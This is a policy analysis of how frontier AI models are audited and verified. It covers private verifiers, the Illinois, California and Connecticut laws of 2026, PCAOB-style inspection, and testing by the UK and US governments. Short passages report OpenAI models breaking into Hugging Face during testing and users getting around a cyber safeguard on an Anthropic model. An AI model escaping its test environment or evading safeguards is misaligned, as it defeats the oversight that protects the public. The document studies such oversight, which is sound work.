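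Where the Act requires a notified body, it gives that body some of the powers that TÜV Rheinland didn't use or the FAA lacked the staff to use well. The body can examine the training data and, if it isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, run its own. It can also get access to the trained model if other checks have proved insufficient. The developer must report planned changes that could affect the system's compliance and get the body's approval for them.

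Self-assessment has weaker protection. National authorities can do some rechecking, because they can demand a developer's documents and investigate a system already on the market. But the developer usually decides whether an update is a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. Boeing made a similar judgement when it described MCAS as an addition to an existing system. A company that sells hiring software could treat a new underlying model as a routine update, and the authority might learn of the change only after applicants complained.

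Sending every hiring tool to a notified body would probably create a queue like the one for medical devices. A less burdensome safeguard would be to require developers to send the authority a short notice whenever they replace the underlying model or add a new function, even if they consider the change minor. Officials could then recheck a few of these systems, without telling developers in advance which ones.

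## Licensing and supervising private verifiers

The EU's notified bodies check products against requirements set by public authorities. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a larger role for private firms. Governments would set the required outcomes and license private verifiers to achieve them, and companies that build or use AI would have to buy oversight from one of these verifiers. Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market. Three American states passed laws in 2026 that each adopt only part of this design.

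### How a regulatory market would work

The government first sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as how often a bank's AI approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. A private firm that wants a licence has to show that its methods achieve that outcome. Companies in the field must then hire a licensed firm, though they can choose which one. The government audits the licensed firms against the same outcome.

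Hadfield and Clark call these firms "private regulators" because, besides checking compliance, they could write detailed rules and penalise companies that break them. A firm that oversees banks, for example, might build its own machine-learning tools and require its client banks to let it sample their transactions automatically. If a competitor found a cheaper way to catch the same amount of fraud, banks would have a reason to switch.

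Regulatory markets are meant to fix two problems. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn broad aims into technical requirements, especially when the technology changes quickly. Most governments have therefore relied on industry standards bodies, but this leaves private actors to make choices about values that voters should control, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation. In a regulatory market, elected governments would keep those choices and private firms would compete over the methods. Hadfield and Clark expect the competition to attract investment in checking tools that they think public agencies are unlikely to build. A verifier could also work in many countries by getting a licence in each, so the countries wouldn't first have to agree on one set of rules.

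An earlier version of the proposal, Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), adds that a government might have to watch only 5 or 10 verifiers instead of 1,000 companies. This is a good reason to license verifiers for AI in hiring or lending, where many companies use the technology, but a weak one for frontier AI. There are so few frontier developers that licensing five verifiers could nearly double the number of organisations the government has to watch.

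### Competing to be lenient

The main objection is that companies will choose the least demanding verifier. A verifier that finds many faults would lose clients to one that finds few, as honest auditors risked doing in Gujarat. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* acknowledges that verifiers may help their clients "cheat on government goals".

Supporters of licensing argue that the government can deter lenient verification by measuring outcomes and withdrawing licences. A verifier whose clients keep causing harm would lose its whole business, a much larger penalty than losing one client. Competitors would also have a reason to report a lenient firm that was taking their clients.

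Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used game theory to study what would make verifiers do good work. In their model, each verifier decides whether to spend money on good tests. AI companies see that decision and then choose whether to take safety precautions. A company that skips them moves faster in a race for a valuable market unless a verifier catches it and slows it down, which only verifiers that invested in good tests can do.

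Paying verifiers a flat fee from public funds doesn't encourage good testing, because a careless verifier gets the same money and saves the cost of the tests. Paying a bounty for each unsafe company caught also fails. When a verifier invests in good tests, its clients notice and start behaving safely, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. The verifier then has no reason to keep investing, and its clients go back to skipping precautions.

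Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays the verifier unless it finds that the verifier missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. In an invented example, if good testing costs $1 million per client and the government pays $3 million, a careful verifier keeps $2 million. A careless one with an unsafe client keeps the full $3 million unless the government notices. Carelessness is therefore more profitable on average if the government has less than a one-in-three chance of noticing.

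The model is heavily simplified, with 50 verifiers and 50 AI companies, far more than the frontier AI market has, and it assumes that companies can see how hard a verifier is working. It also differs from Hadfield and Clark's design, in which companies pay for the oversight. But the result doesn't depend much on who pays, because someone other than the verifier still has to be able to find what the verifier missed. Bova and colleagues conclude that a regulatory market adds to a government's own monitoring but can't replace it.

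### When harms are too rare to measure

Withdrawing verifiers' licences works well for harms that happen often. If a verifier oversees hiring software that screens 10,000 applicants a year, officials can soon see whether the software rejects one group much more often than another. They can compare verifiers on this measure and withdraw the licences of the worst.

Catastrophes don't provide enough data for this. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a careful verifier keeps each client's chance of causing a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year, while a lenient one lets it rise to 3 in 1,000. Each has five clients. Over ten years, the careful verifier has about a 95% chance of keeping a clean record, and the lenient one about 86%. Officials could hardly tell them apart, and might have no clear evidence of the difference until a catastrophe happened.

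For rare harms, the government has to measure something that happens earlier and more often, such as near misses. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, nobody died, but the incident was evidence about the company's controls and about anyone who had approved them. Measuring near misses works only if developers have to report them, including those that occur before release.

Officials could also test verifiers by giving them models with known, hidden faults. If the pass mark is eight faults out of ten, a good verifier that finds 90% of such faults would pass about 93% of the time, and a poor one that finds half would pass about 5% of the time. Officials would therefore learn far more from ten planted faults than from ten years without a catastrophe. However, they can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, and a verifier that recognises a test may try harder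 than usual. The method also suits tests of models better than audits of a whole company. Still, a failed test would give a government a reason to withdraw a licence before anyone gets hurt.

The threat to withdraw a licence also has to be believable. If the law requires every developer to use a licensed verifier and only two exist, withdrawing the licence of one could leave its clients unable to comply. A government in that position would probably let a bad verifier keep its licence.

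### What the state laws require

The 2026 laws each adopt part of Hadfield and Clark's design. Illinois requires large developers to buy an audit but doesn't license the auditors. California will recognise qualified verifiers and register auditors but won't require frontier developers to hire either. Connecticut is running a small voluntary pilot with approved verifiers.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Connecticut pilot |
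|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets checked | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, every year | Volunteers | Companies whose compliance with state law is audited; the law itself requires no audits | Volunteers |
| What the verifier checks | Compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency | The risks of an AI system or model | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Whether a model meets standards for preventing specified harms |
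| Who qualifies the verifier | The developer, under rules on competence and independence | Government Operations Agency | The same agency registers auditors but does not endorse them | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five verifiers |
| Who receives the report | The developer; the state and the public get a redacted copy | No rule for reports on developers; verifiers report on their own methods to the agency and legislature | The audited company | The department gets data and an annual report from each verifier |
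| Legal benefit or penalty | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | The audit is relevant in a lawsuit but does not decide it | An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration | Verification can be evidence in some private lawsuits |
| Start date | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later | In force on 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030 |

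### Illinois: a compulsory audit without a licence

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, including risk thresholds, protection of model weights and the risks of using models internally. An auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material departures. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and describe the evidence it reviewed.

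The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. This is better access than most evaluators have had. But the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises, and can restrict taking notes or keeping copies. These limits help protect secrets, but also make it hard for the auditor to document its findings and even harder for anyone to check the quality of the audit later.

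Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. However, the Act exempts any unredacted reports the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. An explicit right would have been much simpler. Without one, the audited developer initially decides which parts of the report the state can read.

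The auditor needs no licence, but it must show that it is competent, including that it has experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The developer can pay the auditor, but payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. That rule doesn't cover financial interests held by third parties, so an audit firm partly owned by a developer's main competitor could still do the audit. The report must disclose the conflicts of interest of the people who worked on it, but the Act does not expressly require the same for the firm's owners.

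The attorney general can seek a fine if a developer skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it. The maximum fine for a first violation is only 0.2% of the revenue threshold above which the law applies. For a large developer, bad publicity would probably matter more than the fine. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that writes a false report.

Cooley, a law firm, warns AI companies that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to consider how legal privilege applies. This ordinary legal advice shows why a developer may prefer an auditor who writes vaguely. A developer that chooses the auditor and proposes the audit's scope can often get a vague report without asking for anything improper.

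The Center for Democracy and Technology's warning about New York City's hiring audits also applies here, because even a strict auditor would be checking the developer against thresholds the developer had set.

### California: recognised verifiers that nobody has to hire

California's SB 813 was much weaker by the time it became law. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that the attorney general would originally have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. If a certified model then hurt someone, the courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This presumption would have given developers equally strong reasons to volunteer for certification and to look for a lenient certifier.

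In the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A court might well have considered such an audit anyway, so the legal benefit is small. Developers therefore have less reason to seek a lenient verifier, but demand for audits has to come mainly from customers, investors and insurers. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

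The legislature also dropped the part of the bill closest to Hadfield and Clark's first step. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version would have created a state commission to publish two sets of standards, one for meeting California law and a more demanding one for safety. The enacted law instead requires the Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. California will therefore decide who is competent to judge an AI system but not how safe the system has to be. The January 2028 deadline applies to the criteria, and the law sets no date for designating the first IVO.

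AB 1405, signed on the same day, covers a wider group and will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). California's frontier AI law does not require an audit, so for frontier developers the registry will mostly cover audits they choose to commission.

To register, an auditor only has to give its contact details, the laws it audits under, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedures. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. But auditors have to display their registration number in advertisements, and some customers will probably mistake the number for an endorsement.

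The rules of conduct are more useful. Nobody may negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. This rule would have excluded the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic if that assessment had been an audit under this law. Firms can't audit their own work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had a material role at the company in the subject of the audit. An earlier version of the law would also have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law lets them start job talks as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of these rules.

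The auditor's report must state its limitations, including any important evidence or access that was missing. But the auditor must give it only to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to show it to anyone. The regulators and customers who would benefit most from knowing about the gaps may never see the report.

At a legislative hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there are no agreed objective standards for judging AI auditors. According to Citizen Portal, it warned that a registry without such standards would encourage poor audits and breed distrust. This is a fair reason not to treat registration as a sign of quality, but a weaker reason to have no registry, since the state needs to know who is doing audits before it can compare them or investigate complaints.

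### Connecticut: five verifiers and a trial period

Connecticut enacted its pilot on 27 May 2026 as part of a much larger AI law, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. The pilot is the closest of the four to a regulatory market, though developers don't have to take part. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) requires each applicant to name the risks it will check, propose an acceptable level for each, and explain how it will measure whether verified models stay within that level. If the state approves an applicant, the two sign an agreement that sets the scope of the applicant's work.

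Hadfield and Clark wanted the government to set the acceptable level of risk and private verifiers to work out how to achieve it. In Connecticut, by contrast, the verifier first proposes both the level and the method. The Department of Consumer Protection can reject the proposal, but if it lacks the staff to develop an alternative, the verifier's view of acceptable risk will often become the official one.

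A developer can use its verification as evidence when a private party sues over injury or property damage, but only for the risks the verifier was approved to check. It can't use the verification as a defence against the state. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction. These limits are sensible because they reward a developer for getting checked without letting a private certificate stop the attorney general from acting.

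The law also requires verifiers to have procedures for reassessing a model, and if necessary suspending its verification, after a material change to its training data, its intended use or the setting where people use it. This addresses the problem that Boeing's redesigned software exposed. The commissioner can remove a verifier if a verified model causes the kind of harm the programme was meant to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. For rare harms, this power would come too late, but the commissioner can also act before anyone is injured if a verifier's process is "ineffective or misleading".

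The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, with help from the University of Connecticut. It will have at most 18 months of results from no more than five verifiers. The department could learn whether companies volunteer and what the checks cost, but it will learn almost nothing about catastrophic risk unless it also tests how often the verifiers miss problems.

### The federal bills and the patchwork

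Licensed verifiers are only a proposal at the federal level. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has not become law. A bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would also have the federal government license and oversee the IVOs that large frontier developers hire, according to DLA Piper. New York's S10373 is still a bill, and the state's existing frontier AI law, which takes effect in January 2027, doesn't require an audit. Virginia has only ordered officials to study whether an IVO system would work.

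The Illinois Act lets state officials designate federal rules that a developer can follow instead of the state's, provided those rules are at least roughly as strict on incident reporting and independent audits and are meant to reduce the same catastrophic risks. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rules also violates the Illinois Act. A federal licensing system that met these conditions would therefore let a developer buy one audit to satisfy both governments. Congress could also override the state laws and require weaker audits or none.

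The software industry fears that companies will have to satisfy different rules in every state, and Levi and colleagues describe the rules so far as an emerging patchwork. For audits, the burden is still small, because only Illinois requires frontier developers to be audited, and California's agency must try to accept audits that a company has already commissioned for similar purposes. Connecticut's evaluation has to recommend ways for states to recognise each other's verifiers. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for national rules when he signed the two California laws.

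Differences between states may hurt small verifiers more than large developers. A company with billions in revenue can afford several sets of paperwork. A non-profit with 35 staff might have to apply for approval in Connecticut, seek designation and registration in California, and then convince a client that it is competent under Illinois law. If each state wants slightly different evidence, large accounting and consulting firms will have an advantage that has little to do with how well they understand AI.

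### Who inspects the auditors

None of the four laws requires officials to routinely inspect finished audits. California's registry relies on someone reporting misconduct, Connecticut's verifiers report on themselves, and Illinois has no official in charge of auditors. Until 2002, American financial auditing worked similarly, with firms largely reviewing each other.

That system failed badly with Enron, an energy company that hid debts and inflated its profits before going bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Around the time of the bankruptcy, a competing firm, Deloitte, reviewed Andersen's auditing practice and gave it a clean result. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

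The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a non-profit corporation, but it gets its powers from the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, appoints its members and approves its budget. Public companies and brokers must fund it, so audit firms can't cut its income when they dislike its findings. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the board, which writes auditing standards and can fine or ban firms and individuals.

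The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose a sample of finished audits, mostly ones they consider risky. They read the auditor's working papers, question the team members and judge whether they had enough evidence for their opinion. The board publishes serious faults in individual audits, usually without naming the client. Criticisms of the firm's wider quality controls stay private if the firm fixes them within 12 months, which gives it a reason to act quickly.

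### Whether the inspections improve audits

Researchers have found several signs that inspections improve audits. Some countries refused to let the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspect their auditors, so Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not, looking at foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. These differences did not exist before inspections began.

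*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compares companies that the new system reached at different times. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news after its auditor came under public oversight, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

Part of the improvement may come from driving out low-quality firms. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the reform. These auditors were of lower quality than those that stayed, and their former clients got stricter audits from the firms that replaced them.

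This evidence is weaker than the randomised evidence from Gujarat, because nobody can measure the true quality of a financial audit as directly as pollution, and Congress changed many other rules at the same time. Faults are also still common after twenty years of inspections. Inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The share among all audits is probably lower, because inspectors look for risky ones.

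Inspected firms have also cheated. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then revised the working papers for some of those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. PIP's employees had used their advance notice of visits in much the same way. An AI inspectorate would also need to keep its inspection plans secret.

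The studies provide fairly good evidence for inspecting auditors, and it is stronger than the evidence for relying on licences and complaints. They don't show how much an inspectorate would improve audits in a field where people haven't agreed on what a good audit is.

### An auditor of auditors for AI

An AI version of the PCAOB, sometimes called an "auditor of auditors", would register verification firms, inspect a share of their work and publish any faults. It could fine a firm or stop it from doing further audits. Officials could then judge verifiers by the quality of their work without waiting for a disaster, which would provide most of what is needed to answer Hadfield and Clark's critics when harms are rare.

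A body supervising AI auditors couldn't simply copy the PCAOB's methods. Because there are only a handful of large frontier developers, a small yearly sample of audits would reveal little about any one audit firm, and a firm that expected no inspection that year might be less careful. The body could instead inspect every compulsory audit, at least at first. It would also have to judge work for which few standards exist. The PCAOB can check whether an auditor confirmed a company's bank balance, but an AI inspector would often have to judge whether a team tried hard enough to get a model to show a dangerous ability, and reasonable experts may disagree about that.

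Inspectors also need the auditor's working papers. California requires registered auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years. Illinois lets the developer restrict notes and copies, so an inspector might find few records to review. The developer could instead keep the auditor's complete file on its own premises, in a locked room or on a secure computer, with a legal duty to preserve it and give inspectors access. This would protect secrets about as well as the present Illinois rule does.

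A compulsory fee on developers would be a safer source of funding than voluntary contributions, for the same reasons that apply to funding evaluators. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its Act, so it could add the cost of inspections to that charge without creating a new kind of tax.

Even a legally protected body depends on political support. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the provision was dropped in the Senate. An AI inspectorate would have fewer allies at first, and the companies paying for it would be among the country's largest.

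### Finding enough qualified auditors

An inspectorate would draw its staff from the same small group of specialists that verifiers need. If eight developers each need a yearly audit that takes 12 people six months, the audits would require 48 people full-time. That is a large share of the few hundred specialists in Brundage and colleagues' estimate, most of whom already have other work.

Illinois may have eased this shortage by asking mainly for a compliance audit. An accounting firm can check whether a company published a report on time or followed its approval process, and hire a few AI specialists for the technical questions. The Act's wording on competence seems to allow this. The risk is that the accountants will treat the hard technical judgements as a small part of the job and nobody will examine them closely.

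Computing costs can also keep out new verifiers. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used came from the same family as one that was involved in the attack. A small firm would struggle to pay that much, but accepting free access from the company under investigation makes it more dependent on that company. States that want independent verifiers should pay for this access or require developers to provide it to every qualified verifier on the same terms.

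Accreditation, a formal check that an auditor is competent, can worsen the shortage of auditors in the short run. The 600 small accounting firms that left the market after 2002 were easy to replace because other firms could take their clients. But if strict rules removed two of five competent AI auditors, developers might face long waits, as Europe's medical-device makers did. Very loose rules would let in many firms whose approval means little. A reasonable compromise would be to accredit firms for specific tasks, such as checking security controls or testing biological risks, and let them form teams. A firm that tests biological risks would then not have to prove that it can also audit a board of directors.

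Illinois's first audits fall due from 1 January 2028, the date by which California must publish its criteria for a competent verifier. Connecticut's pilot will have been running for only six months by then. Unless the states share their work early, Illinois developers will have to choose their first auditors before any of the three states has had time to learn which auditors do the job well.

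## Testing by government bodies

Several governments already test frontier models themselves rather than relying only on private verifiers. A government tester doesn't depend on fees from the developer and can use classified information. But it may still need access from the developer and permission from politicians to publish. Britain, the United States and the European Union have handled these problems in different ways.

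| | UK AI Security Institute | United States | European Commission's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements; no statute | Voluntary agreements and an executive order of June 2026 | The EU AI Act |
| Access | Whatever developers agree to give | The same, with an invitation to submit some models up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | Can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code |
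| Risks covered | Cyber, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, weak safeguards and some social effects | Cyber only in the classified process; mainly cyber, biological and chemical at the Commerce Department's centre | Any "systemic risk", with four risks that developers must always assess under the Code of Practice |
| Publication | Many results, sometimes months after a release | Classified tests, an unpublished framework and few recent reports | Full reports go to the AI Office, and the public gets summaries where needed |
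| After a bad result | The developer may fix the problem, and other agencies may issue warnings | The order sets no consequence, but the Commerce Department has used export controls | Compulsory fixes, fines, or removal from the EU market |

### Britain: testing by invitation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No law gives it a right to see a model or delay a release, so its access depends on developers. This arrangement worked fairly well for its cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra, for which it got a version without cyber safeguards, but badly for GPT-5.5, whose final safeguards it could not verify.

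AISI makes up for some of this with money, staff and connections. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the funding gap at about eightfold because it counts only CAISI's regular $10 million a year, while Transformer also counts half of a two-year loan. Both comparisons imply that AISI gets $80 million to $90 million a year.

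Developers have a practical reason to invite AISI to test their models, because it finds faults they can fix. Transformer notes that the documents published with GPT-5.6 and with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is a rough measure of what each body found, since developers decide what goes into those documents and CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

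AISI also has influence within government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to work at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which can warn the organisations an attacker might target. These connections give AISI's findings more weight than its legal position alone would, but a new prime minister could easily end them.

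### The American centre and the June order

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, announced agreements on 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in 2024, and a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) that these continued on updated terms.

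CAISI therefore had access to models from five leading developers, but its political position was weak. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department also took its description of the May agreements off its website without explanation.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave the main role in cyber testing to other agencies. It requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination"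 after consulting other officials, which could mean that the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or both.

The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether a model it was building was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under the text, the government would have access for up to 30 days before the developer planned to release the model "to other trusted partners". Press accounts usually describe the 30 days as coming before a wider release, but the public might have to wait considerably longer.

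The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval for new models. It also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not use the order to challenge the decision.

The order does not mention CAISI, and it requires the responsible agencies only to consult NIST's director. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that CISA, one of the agencies in charge, was poorly prepared for the work. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA was therefore likely to do much of the technical work.

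### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's account of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, those officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

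The pause was partial. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the reported instruction. In August Representative Ro Khanna made the narrower complaint that CAISI had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). CAISI probably kept testing but published much less, particularly about American models.

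### What followed a bad result

The order sets no penalty for a dangerous model, but the government had other ways to act. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend exports of both models and to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting both down, as Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reported.

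By Anthropic's account, the government believed users could get around a safeguard meant to stop Fable from finding software flaws for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the method it was shown had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Two weeks later the government relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

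In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a single unnamed source for this and describes it as the first such request before a launch. The limits ended in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said that CAISI had done the testing and that OpenAI's technical experts were in Washington to answer questions.

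CAISI's tests, which were voluntary, may have had little effect on either decision. Its director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what Anthropic's models could do, and CAISI seems to have tested one of them days before the shutdown. But Transformer attributes the outcome mainly to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Anthropic had to obey a legal order, but outsiders had no published threshold or test result to compare it with.

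### A framework that nobody outside could read

A White House official said the agencies finished the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). On 4 August, White House staff went over it with selected companies. Three unnamed sources told Axios that the administration did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The June order makes the cyber benchmarking classified, but it neither requires publication of the framework nor calls for it to be secret. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on it.

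Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, with no oversight from Congress or the public. That claim goes further than the order's text, which rules out compulsory approval, but the two episodes in June make the worry understandable.

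In September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the list of trusted partners, the scheme's legal authority, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse. The government refused to release anything, despite an agreement the two sides had reached that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

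In a letter of 30 October, the White House refused to release any of its 30 records on a framework for reviewing AI models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the attached index of the records, which total 60 pages. One is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies naming partners cleared for early access. The government withheld the framework on grounds that include national security and the protection of internal deliberations. It withheld the partners' names partly because they came from confidential customer lists.

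On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its published mandate is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of security risks, which leaves classified evaluations to others. In November it still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that a White House office had recently asked the centre to report to it informally.

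A bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and raise its budget to $20 million. Transformer considers this useful protection against a hostile administration. Officials would find it hard to sideline the centre quietly if Congress had listed its duties, but the law would also need to require the centre to publish its results, or officials could still have it test without releasing them.

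### What secrecy protects and what it costs

There is a good case for keeping some of this work secret. A full report on a model's hacking ability could help an attacker choose a model, decide what to use it for and get past its safeguards. Publishing the test tasks would let developers train their models on them, which would ruin the test. A company that expects its customer list to become public will share less with the government next time. According to Bot Mutiny, the letter of 30 October claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

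These arguments apply much better to the tasks, the transcripts and the partners' names than to the rules of the scheme. Participating companies have already read the framework. If its seven pages explain who decides, how long the review lasts and what a developer can do if it disagrees, an attacker would gain very little from reading them. The government says in its letter that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. That may be true of a threshold for cyberattacks, but it is hard to believe of every paragraph.

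Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. AISI's tests have shown that cyber results depend heavily on the software around a model and on the budget for each attempt. If the NSA decided that a model fell below its threshold, outside evaluators could not tell how large a budget the testers had used, and they could not repeat the test or improve on it. In a letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd asked them to let CAISI publish where possible (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped businesses avoid insecure models. He also wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, so he does not appear to oppose classified testing.

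When the public cannot check the evidence behind a decision, it cannot tell whether the decision was technical or political. The administration had a record of conflict with Anthropic before it restricted the company's models. It may have acted only on security evidence, but nobody outside could verify that. Companies that were not invited to the August meetings had to guess how the scheme worked, as did allied governments.

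AISI reported GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber results and the test conditions without publishing a method of attack, which suggests that a government can report a useful result while keeping the dangerous details secret. The American agencies could report their results in much the same way after a short delay, and keep only the most sensitive tests fully classified.

### Adding an outside assessor to classified tests

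The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes that would keep the benchmarking classified. It reads the June order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. One change would therefore have the Defense Department name federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are non-profit bodies that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience of working with the agencies concerned. Federal officials would still make the final decision.

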